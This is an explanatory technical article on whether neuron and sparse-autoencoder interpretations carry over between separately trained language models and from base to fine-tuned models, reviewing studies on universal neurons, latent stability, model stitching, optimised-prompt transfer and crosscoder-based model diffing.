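Work on one model's neurons can be reused for another model only if the second model has neurons that have the same function. A neuron's index doesn't help to find its counterpart, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The 4,096 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 medium can be arranged in more than 10^13,000 equivalent orders, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces.

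### Finding a counterpart

Researchers usually look for counterparts by comparing behaviour. They run both models on the same text, record the activations, and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The measure is the Pearson correlation, which Choi and colleagues also used to score descriptions. In this invented example, the counterpart of neuron 5 in model A is neuron 812 in model B:

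| | A | cat | and | a | dog | Correlation with A's neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, neuron 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | |
| Model B, neuron 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Model B, neuron 812 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.97 |

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compares neurons across five versions of GPT-2 medium with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For every neuron in one version, it finds the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of the Pile.

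Comparing any two of these models involves about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons, with one neuron from each model. Updating all the correlations takes roughly 28 times as many multiplications per token as running one model, which has about 345 million weights. Gurnee and colleagues describe this amount of computation as an obstacle to studying larger models. They suggest comparing only neighbouring layers, because the best matches tend to be at similar depths.

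The best of 98,304 candidates may correlate fairly well with a neuron by luck. Two layers that carry similar information may also produce correlated units even if no individual neuron has a true counterpart. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which turns every unit into a random mixture of the layer's neurons (approximately a rotation of the layer). They then searched the mixtures for the best match too, and calculated for each neuron

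excess correlation = average over the four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

If a neuron's best matches in the four models have an average correlation of 0.80 and the best mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

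### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size and has less than a third of its share.

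A neuron with a good match in one of the other versions usually had a good match in all of them. Among universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, a neuron's highest and lowest correlations with its matches in the four other versions differed by only about 0.1 on average.

Most universal neurons have a simple description. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to |
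|---|---|
| Single token | A particular word or piece of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responds to the letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is |
| Grammar | Negation, plurals or verb forms |
| Topic | Medical text, or places in one region such as Canada or Japan |

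Others are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A few make the model's predictions more or less certain without changing their order much.

Before the nonlinear function is applied, a universal neuron's value is usually negative and occasionally very high, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The values of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. This is a problem for reusing optimised texts, because top examples already explain neurons that respond to a single word or an obvious topic well, so a compute-intensive search is least necessary for them.

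The count of 1,253 also overstates how many distinct roles the models share. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the start of a text, and several duplicates can have the same best match in another model.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five versions of GPT-2 small through training. Universal neurons made up 4.74% of all neurons after 100,000 steps and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers. Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately and used only 5 million tokens, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found.

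Setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons changed very little. They don't explain this result, which is hard to believe because those neurons make up about 94% of the model's total. It is safer to conclude that universal neurons matter to the model than that the rest are dispensable.

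### Larger models and different families

Two separately trained models are about as similar as they can be when only their starting weights differ. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models of up to 30 billion weights from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran each pair on about 10 million tokens and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so it can accept weaker matches than the threshold of 0.5 does.

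The number of matches grew with the number of neurons N roughly as

matches = c · N^α

with α between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons therefore gives only three to five times as many matches. Over the range of models that Dravid and colleagues studied, from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, the matched share would fall to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

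Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which features compete for neurons. They rank the features by how much each helps to predict text, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. The variable s_r measures how cleanly one neuron isolates that feature from the others. In this model, training maximises

Σ r^−β · log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN

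where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature brings diminishing returns, and the limit means that the total amount of isolation is proportional to the number of neurons.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. The ratio r^−β / (1 + s_r) is therefore equal for all of them, which gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up these values shows that N grows in proportion to r₀^β, so r₀ grows only as N^(1/β). If β is 2, a network needs four times as many neurons to isolate twice as many features. The less important features remain in superposition, and each network mixes them in its own way, so the neurons that carry them have no counterpart elsewhere.

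Dravid and colleagues built this model to explain the slow growth, so its ability to do so is weak evidence for it. But it also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as language models grow, while unmatched neurons stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how strongly each neuron's output weights concentrate on a few tokens, although this is only a rough measure of what a neuron responds to.

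In one example, a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection.

Larger models have more neurons whose explanations might carry over to a separately trained model, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the total. Most neurons would still need to be studied from scratch in each model.

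### Latents from separately trained SAEs

Latents are usually easier to interpret than neurons, so they might also recur more reliably. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this under very favourable conditions in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations of the same model, with the data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights.

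Since all these SAEs read the same activations, Paulo and Belrose could compare their weights directly. They paired latents one-to-one across SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. In an earlier account of the work, EleutherAI reports that pairing 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The time grows with the cube of the number of latents, so doubling that number would make pairing take about eight times as long.

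Some latents without a counterpart had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A search for the strongest input to the first latent would give a sensible result with no counterpart in the second SAE.

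The type of SAE makes a large difference to how many latents reappear across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. With a common design that keeps only the 64 most active latents at each token, 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With the basic design, which penalises total activation, 81% were stable and less than 1% unstable, but the reconstruction was less accurate.

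*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports an even larger effect of sparsity. About 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. A figure such as 30% therefore applies only to the SAE design and model on which it was measured.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely these activate. Unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced their number, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

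### How whole spaces can match when units do not

Different models represent text in related ways, even though so few units recur between them. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They ran 2,048 texts through each model and, for every text at every layer, found the ten other texts with the most similar activations.

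For one article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Two random sets of ten texts would share about 0.05 on average. Layer 30 of Llama shared none of its neighbours with layer 10, but shared six with layer 40 of Gemma. Across all the models, layers at a similar relative depth tended to have the most similar neighbours.

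This agreement does not depend on individual units, because rotating the whole space does not change the distances between activations. In the invented example below, model B represents three texts exactly as model A does, but with the space rotated by 45 degrees.

| Text | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About dogs | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| About tax | 0 | 4 | −2.8 | 2.8 |
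| About dog licence fees | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.2 |

The distance between any two texts is the same in both models, but their units respond differently. Unit 2 responds most to the text about tax in model A and to the text about dog licences in model B, where both units respond to a mixture of the two subjects. Model B still contains a direction for dogs, the sum of its two units divided by √2. A researcher would find that direction by comparing the spaces, but not by comparing the units one by one.

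Neurons in a feed-forward layer are not completely free to rotate like this, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This helps explain why some neurons match much better than random mixtures of neurons do.

SAEs can differ for a similar reason. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, while the other 20 lay in the same two-dimensional plane. SAEs trained from different starting weights recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Within the plane, each SAE learned a different set of directions, and a given latent reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

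In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one SAE likewise occupied nearly the same region of the space as those from another, even though the individual latents differed. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

If two spaces differ mainly by a rotation or a similar change, a simple conversion between them should carry over directions that have no matching unit. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such conversions between small and large models from the same family:

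h_B ≈ h_A P + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' residual stream vectors for the same text, P is a matrix and b is a vector of constants. A second conversion runs in the opposite direction. To test the conversions, Chen and colleagues began processing a text in GPT-2 small, converted the activations halfway through, and finished in GPT-2 medium. The cross-entropy was 3.08, almost the same as for GPT-2 small alone (3.07) but worse than for GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). The conversion from Gemma 2 2B to 9B was less successful, with a cross-entropy of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone.

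The same conversions can move an SAE to a larger model. Chen and colleagues convert the larger model's activation to the smaller model's space, apply the SAE there, and convert the reconstruction back. Because the conversions are linear apart from added constants, they could fold them into the SAE's weights to get an SAE that runs directly on the larger model.

The SAE transferred from the smaller model was better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can only use as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It was more useful as a starting point for further training. In the transfer from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, this further training reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation, even after including the computation used to train the conversions. The saving disappears for small dictionaries, because training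 the conversions takes more computation than it saves.

Chen and colleagues tested only models from the same family with the same tokens. Even among these, some latents transferred better than others. Latents that responded to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those that responded to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Directions that make a model reply in a particular language transferred for some languages but not for others.

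The conversion can provide a new target for activation maximisation, but not a text that maximises it. A researcher could convert a latent's direction to the larger model and start a new search there, or test the old text on the converted direction. Chen and colleagues measured a saving in training SAEs, not in searching for texts.

### Moving an optimised prompt to another model

Text, unlike a direction, can be given to any language model without conversion. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested whether optimised prompts keep their effect when given to other models. For each of 41 types of fact, such as a person's place of birth, they used AutoPrompt to find a five-token prompt that makes a model complete the fact. They tested 15 models of three different designs.

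The table gives the percentage of facts that a model completed correctly. The last row comes from a version of AutoPrompt that uses BERT-base to generate candidate tokens and T5-large to select among them.

| Prompts optimised on | Tested on BERT-base | Tested on GPT-2 medium | Tested on T5-large | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.1 | 14.4 | 32.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.0 | 18.6 | 28.9 | 18.9 |
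| T5-large | 20.8 | 12.5 | 42.0 | 18.9 |
| BERT-base and T5-large | 41.1 | 16.3 | 44.5 | 29.5 |

Prompts usually worked best on the model that produced them, and better on a different size of the same model than on a model of a different design. Using two models together helped only with the right pair. When T5-large proposed the tokens and GPT-2 medium chose from them, the average fell to 16.0.

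Even the best average is unimpressive. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score 26.9%, although this requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

Prompts may transfer poorly partly because models divide text into tokens differently. AutoPrompt can join pieces of words into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split differently. Rakotonirina and colleagues found a higher proportion of real words in prompts from the best pair of models (86%) than in those from BERT-base alone (82%). Another pair produced even more real words without transferring better, so tokenisation cannot be the full explanation. Texts optimised for a neuron often contain fragments such as "exampl", so they have the same weakness.

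Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) report more successful transfer in *Prompts have evil twins*. They used GCG to find garbled prompts that make a model produce nearly the same replies as an ordinary prompt. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". They optimised 100 such prompts on the chat model Vicuna-7B, ran them on other models, and asked GPT-4 to rate whether each reply answered the original prompt.

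On GPT-4, 62 of the 100 replies received the highest rating, compared with 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, 75 on Gemini Pro and 71 on Vicuna-7B, the model for which the prompts were made. Surprisingly, Gemini Pro did better than Vicuna-7B, probably because many prompts still contain the important words, such as "aerate soil" here, and a capable model can guess the rest. Each search also started from a readable prompt written by GPT-4. The result may therefore show that models are good at interpreting damaged text, rather than that the garbled parts affect them all in the same way.

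The studies disagree about whether prompts transfer better from larger models to smaller ones or from smaller to larger. Within the Pythia family, Melamed and colleagues found that prompts from larger models worked well on smaller ones, but the reverse worked less well. *RLPrompt* (2022) found the opposite for prompts that perform tasks such as classification, and Rakotonirina and colleagues also found larger losses for prompts from larger models.

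The studies used different measures, which may explain part of this. Melamed and colleagues measured how closely one prompt reproduces the effect of another, while the other two studies measured success at a task, which a larger model may manage even with a poor prompt. Adversarial strings, which are meant to make models misbehave, have also had mixed results when moved between models.

### Effects on outputs and effects on a single neuron

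A prompt can keep its effect on a model's output without activating the same internal units, because many different activations can produce the same reply. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes a 2023 analysis in which machine-generated prompts often took different paths through a model's layers than comparable natural text did. If two texts can produce similar outputs through different paths in one model, similar outputs from two models are weak evidence about their individual neurons.

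The studies of universal neurons measure individual units, but only on ordinary text. If two neurons in different models both have an activation of about 7 on "for example" and 0 on almost everything else, they are almost perfectly correlated. An optimised string might raise one to 10 and leave the other at 1, but this would not affect the correlation because the string never appears in the corpus used to compute it.

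Neither the prompt studies nor the neuron studies show whether a text optimised for one neuron also excites its counterpart in another model. The prompt studies use optimised text but measure only the models' outputs, while the neuron studies measure neurons but use text that was not optimised.

Cardoso and colleagues did not test this either. They state briefly that latents are specific to each model, as a reason for ruling out surrogates, which are models that stand in for the target model during a search. The statement is correct in that a latent's number and weights mean nothing in another model. Paulo and Belrose's results support an even stronger statement, since many latents do not recur in a second SAE on the same model.

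But the evidence does not rule out using surrogates. Some units do have counterparts, and Chen and colleagues' conversions can provide a corresponding direction for some of the others. A surrogate can also be useful without being accurate. ADAPT already takes some of its candidate tokens from the model's ordinary predictions, which contain no information about the target latent, and then tests them. Candidates from a similar latent in a smaller model might well be better, and testing them on the real target would remove the bad ones.

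A direct test would be fairly simple. A researcher could optimise a text for each of the 1,253 universal neurons in one version of GPT-2 medium, then run the texts through the other four versions. All five versions tokenise text in the same way, so tokenisation would not confuse the result. The researcher would compare each counterpart neuron's activation on the optimised text with its activation on its own top examples, and do the same for randomly chosen neurons as a control. Even at the 200 seconds per run that EPO took on the much larger Pythia-12B, the searches would take about 70 GPU-hours. Including both fluent and garbled texts would show whether fluency helps a text to transfer.

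Even if every text transferred perfectly, the researcher would save little computation, avoiding 1,253 searches in the second model but still needing 97,051. Finding the matching neurons also requires running both models over millions of tokens of text, and the same pass could record top examples for every neuron in the second model.

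## Comparisons before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning doesn't change a neuron's position in the network, so researchers don't need to search for a matching neuron as they would between separately trained models. The fine-tuned model also usually divides text into the same tokens, so they can run the base model's optimised texts and top examples on it unchanged. They still have to find out whether the neuron responds to the same things as before.

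### When the stronger text stays stronger

Simple arithmetic shows how much a neuron must change before it prefers a different text. The derivation that follows does not come from a published source. Write f(t) for the neuron's activation on text t in the base model, f′(t) for its activation in the fine-tuned model, and d(t) = f′(t) − f(t) for the change. Suppose that text a beats text b in the base model by a gap g = f(a) − f(b). After fine-tuning,

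f′(b) − f′(a) = [d(b) − d(a)] − g

so b overtakes a only if it gains more than g relative to a. Raising or lowering every activation by the same amount cannot reverse the order, and neither can multiplying them all by the same positive number.

In the table, the base activations are three of EPO's results for the "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B, and the changes are invented.

| End of the text | Base model | Change | Fine-tuned model |
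|---|---|---|---|
| "(so for example" | 10.1 | −1.5 | 8.6 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.9 | −0.5 | 8.4 |
| "ejemplo" | 7.6 | +1.5 | 9.1 |

The second text gains 1.0 on the first, less than the gap of 1.2, so it remains weaker. The third gains 3.0, more than its gap of 2.5, and becomes the strongest.

If no activation changes by more than ε, no gap larger than 2ε can reverse. The old best text also stays within 2ε of the new best one, because

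f′(old) ≥ f(old) − ε ≥ f(new) − ε ≥ f′(new) − 2ε

In the table, ε is 1.5, so the old text could have fallen up to 3.0 behind. It actually fell 0.5 behind.

A neuron's description is usually more robust than its single best text. The two strongest texts for the "for example" neuron had almost equal activations, so a tiny change could swap their order, but the description would stay the same because both contained the word "example". Other kinds of text reached activations of only about 5. One of them would have to gain about 5 relative to the example phrases before a new search led to a different description.

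In practice, ε is hard to know because it has to cover every text that a search might return, including gibberish, and measurements on web pages or chats may not apply to gibberish. Search results for this neuron also varied widely between runs, so searches before and after fine-tuning could return different texts even if the neuron had not changed.

### Evidence that units keep their roles

Davies compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B by labelling each neuron with the token that best matches its input weights. The label was the same in both versions for 75.4% of neurons and different for about 113,000. The dog neuron kept its label. When Davies clamped it at a high value and asked the Instruct model for its favourite animal, the answers were always about dogs, whereas the unaltered model's answers also included elephants, cats and sloths.

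The 75.4% figure could understate or overstate how many neurons still respond to the same text. If "dog" and "dogs" are nearly tied as a neuron's top token, a tiny change can swap them without affecting what the neuron does. But a neuron can keep its label and still respond differently, because the label doesn't depend on the gate weights or on changes in earlier layers.

Other researchers have tested whether neurons keep their effect on the output. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised its perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) from 6.48 to 22,315. Masking the same neurons in other versions of the model, including the base model, was similarly destructive. Masking seven neurons in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the same seven in related models, produced similar results.

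*CRANE* (2026) identified neurons that matter for particular languages in the base version of Llama 2 7B, then masked the same neurons in the chat version. The chat model became worse at the target language, most notably Vietnamese. *CRANE* takes this to mean that the neurons kept some of their influence. In both studies, neurons that mattered before fine-tuning still mattered afterwards, but this does not establish that the same texts excite them. The few neurons that can wreck a model's predictions are also unlikely to be typical.

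SAEs allow a broader test, because a researcher can apply the base model's SAE to the fine-tuned model's activations. On Mistral-7B, replacing the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the base SAE's reconstruction gives almost the same cross-entropy as using an SAE trained on the chat model. The base SAE fails badly on fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, whose activations are unusually large. Training it on another 5 million tokens fixes this and makes it about as accurate as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

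The first-generation Gemma 2B is an exception. Its base SAE does not transfer to the chat version, probably because fine-tuning changed the model's weights far more than usual.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, tested SAE transfer at six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model like LLaDA. At five of them, the base SAE worked about as well on the instruction-tuned model as an SAE trained on that model. At the deepest, layer 27, the base SAE did much more damage to the model's predictions.

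A reconstruction score averages over all the latents, so it can hide changes in individual ones. The course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compared latents one at a time, correlating each latent's activations in the base and fine-tuned models on the same text. The average correlation was 0.958 between Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned for mathematics. It was 0.39 between the first-generation Gemma 2B and a version fine-tuned for Python, although about 10% of the sampled latents exceeded 0.8. The Python model had been fine-tuned twice, first for chat and then for code.

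An early sign of this difference was the average cosine similarity of the raw activations, which was 0.965 for the Mistral pair and 0.669 for the Gemma pair. Measuring it takes little compute, just one pass of each model over a sample of text, so it is a useful first check before reusing old explanations, though two pairs are too few to establish a reliable cut-off. The sample in each case was the SAE's own training text, and the models might differ more on mathematics and code, the focus of the fine-tuning.

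### Evidence that the inputs change

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion weights, at three layers each, and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction remained good, becoming only 7 to 9% worse, but the active latents changed considerably. Most of the loss in reconstruction came from switching the test text from web pages to chats, and the change of model added only 2 to 3%. The Qwen2.5 models lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in their base training data.

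They then ran both versions of each model on the same web text and selected the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each one, they calculated

overlap = latents active in both models / latents active in at least one

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. These SAEs keep 100 latents active per token, so the two models share about 67 of them at an overlap of 0.5 and about 18 at 0.1. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents activate rather than creating new ones.

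The result applies only to tokens selected because their activations had diverged, and the paper does not report the overlap for the other 83% to 87% of tokens. The measure also weights the strongest latent and the hundredth strongest equally, although a slight change could push the hundredth off the list. A latent's top examples depend mostly on its strongest activations, which could be more stable than the overlap suggests.

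Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, applied the same overlap measure to neurons. For each of 1,200 instructions, they selected the neurons that activated positively on the largest share of its tokens, once before fine-tuning and once after. The average overlap for each type of instruction ranged from 0.51 to 0.62 for Llama 2, 0.38 to 0.43 for Mistral-7B and 0.44 to 0.59 for a Qwen mixture-of-experts model. If the two sets were the same size, these overlaps would mean that they shared 55% to 77% of their neurons.

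The number of selected neurons in each layer followed much the same pattern before and after fine-tuning, so a summary by layer would have hidden most of the change. The test counts neurons that are often positive, even if only slightly, and misses a neuron that responds strongly to a single rare word. The overlap in selected neurons is therefore weak evidence about whether the text that activates each neuron most strongly has changed.

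In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) followed the changes during training. He fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The table gives the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, for the raw residual stream and for the latents of a large SAE trained on the original model.

| Task | Raw activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
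|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Handling harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each and the last had only 50, which may explain its smaller change. Most of the decline came early. In the first task, the similarity of the latents in layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples.

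The contrast between the columns is less surprising than it looks. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.96 still allows a difference of 28% of that length. These SAEs also set a latent to zero until its input passes a threshold, which can turn a small change into a large one. Suppose that two latents have a threshold of 5:

| | Inputs to the two latents | Latent activations |
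|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.2, 4.8 | 5.2, 0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.8, 5.2 | 0, 5.2 |

The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but the activations have a similarity of zero. A change of this size would not affect a passage that gives a latent an input of 50. The top examples could therefore be stable even when similarity on ordinary tokens is low, but Chopra did not compare them.

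He also reports changes in latents unrelated to the training task. In layer 22, programming latents made up four of the ten that his method flagged after the sentence task and five of the twenty flagged after school mathematics. These samples are small, and he found the latents by pushing the original activations along the main directions of change, not by comparing the two models on new text. The finding is a reason to check latents outside the subject of the fine-tuning, but not a good estimate of how many have changed.

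### How a dictionary can still fit

An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well both before and after fine-tuning while using different latents, because the reconstruction score doesn't depend on which latents it uses. For example, an SAE might have two latents with output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a sentence produces the activation (4, 0) in the base model and (0, 4) in the fine-tuned one, the SAE reconstructs both perfectly, but the sentence activates the first latent before fine-tuning and the second after it. Someone who compared only the reconstruction scores would miss this change.

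Something similar explains how a neuron can keep its weights and respond to different text. Before the nonlinear function, an ungated neuron computes x · w, the residual stream times its input weights. Fine-tuning changes this by

x′ · w′ − x · w = x · (w′ − w) + (x′ − x) · w′

The first term comes from the neuron's own weights, which Davies compared. The second comes from changes in the earlier layers. For example, if the neuron's weights w stay at (2, 0) while its input x moves from (3, 1) to (1, 1), w · x falls from 6 to 2. Deeper neurons receive changes from more layers, which may be why transfer failed only at the deepest layer of Dream-7B and why Chopra's latents changed most in layer 22.

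The evidence is therefore stronger for reusing a base model's SAE than for reusing the explanation of any particular latent. It also suggests that many neurons keep roughly the same role, especially in early and middle layers and after light fine-tuning, but these averages don't show which ones.

### Model diffing

Model diffing compares two models' internals to find what changed. Researchers could use it to identify which neurons and latents need a new explanation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that, as models become more complex, knowing what changed is more valuable than analysing each new model exhaustively.

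The best-known tool for this is the crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once. Each latent j has a single activation f_j, calculated from both models, and two output vectors:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(base)

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(chat)

Each sum also includes a constant. A latent whose base vector has zero length contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model, so researchers took such latents to be concepts the model had learned during fine-tuning.

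Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these "chat-only" latents are artefacts of how the crosscoder is trained. The original crosscoder penalises each latent in proportion to its activation multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors, which can produce these artefacts in two ways.

A weak contribution can shrink to nothing. Suppose that a latent's activation is 1 and that the concept contributes a vector of length c to one model. The best length s for that model's output vector minimises

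(c − s)² + λs

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The answer is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With invented values of λ = 2, c = 10 in the chat model and c = 0.8 in the base model, the two vectors have lengths of 9 and 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, but the concept was present in both.

The crosscoder can also split one concept into two latents. A shared latent with two vectors is penalised the same as a base-only latent and a chat-only latent together, with one vector each, so splitting the concept adds no penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with vectors that pointed in exactly the same direction.

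To detect both errors, they compared how much of the activation each chat-only latent could account for in the base model and in the chat model. In Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, and most failed this test. A different design keeps only the most active latents in each batch and has no penalty on vector length. It labelled fewer latents as chat-only, and most passed.

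About 40% of the chat-only latents in the better design activated mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A search that optimises twelve ordinary tokens without a template would probably never activate these latents. The top examples from a scan of web text would miss them too.

Even the better design cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different text. Barez and colleagues add that the direction of an existing feature can rotate during fine-tuning, which makes it look new. They recommend treating a feature's apparent exclusivity as a hypothesis to test further. They also warn that even if the feature appears to be absent from the base model, that model may still have a representation that can produce the same behaviour.

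*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares models with different designs by reserving separate groups of latents for each model and for what they share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is for narrow fine-tuning, where the differences are small. It found latents with a confirmed effect on behaviour in all ten of its test models, while SAE-based methods did so in four to six. The paper calls this a false-positive rate of zero, but the figure counts test models in which the method found nothing useful, so it does not show that every flagged latent was a real change.

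Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, took a more direct approach. They kept the base model's feed-forward layers frozen and trained a small set of features, called an adapter, to supply the difference:

fine-tuned layer(x) ≈ base layer(x) + adapter(x)

The study applied this method to a mathematics model with 7 billion weights and a version trained to reason at length. Between 0.1 and 10 adapter features were active per token, compared with 20 to 200 when similar tools reproduce a whole layer. A language model classified about 48% of the features as general language, 37% as technical content and 9% as reasoning. Judging by these labels, someone who rechecked only units related to reasoning would miss most of the changes.

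The adapter can also narrow down which features a specific behaviour depends on. The reasoning model's use of hesitation words such as "Wait" depended on about 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total. Removing them more than halved the length of its responses, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The adapter identifies the inputs on which the feed-forward computation changed but, like a crosscoder, does not show whether a concept is new. It also leaves out changes to attention.

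Researchers can sometimes predict which latents fine-tuning will change. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems. Beforehand, they put worked solutions from the same data into the model's prompt and recorded which latents in one layer responded. This correctly identified 57 of the 100 latents that later changed most. The resulting shortlist is useful but incomplete, and those 100 latents accounted for only 25% of the total change in the layer.

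### What to reuse and what to recheck

The texts optimised on the base model are worth keeping as tests of the fine-tuned model because they take little compute to run. A single pass over the texts measures every neuron on each one, so it would also show if a text optimised for one neuron now excites another.

Old descriptions are also cheap to test. Retesting the best description for each activation sign of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would cost about $200 at the rate Choi and colleagues paid for scoring, plus the cost of the scan that supplies new test passages. That scan also provides new top examples, and it should include chats in the model's own template.

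If an SAE needs updating, continuing to train the old one is better than starting again. SAEs trained from different random starts differ even on the same model, so comparing the old SAE with a new one would mix the effects of fine-tuning with those of the random start. Continued training may still shift the latents, so the most important ones need new top-activating examples.

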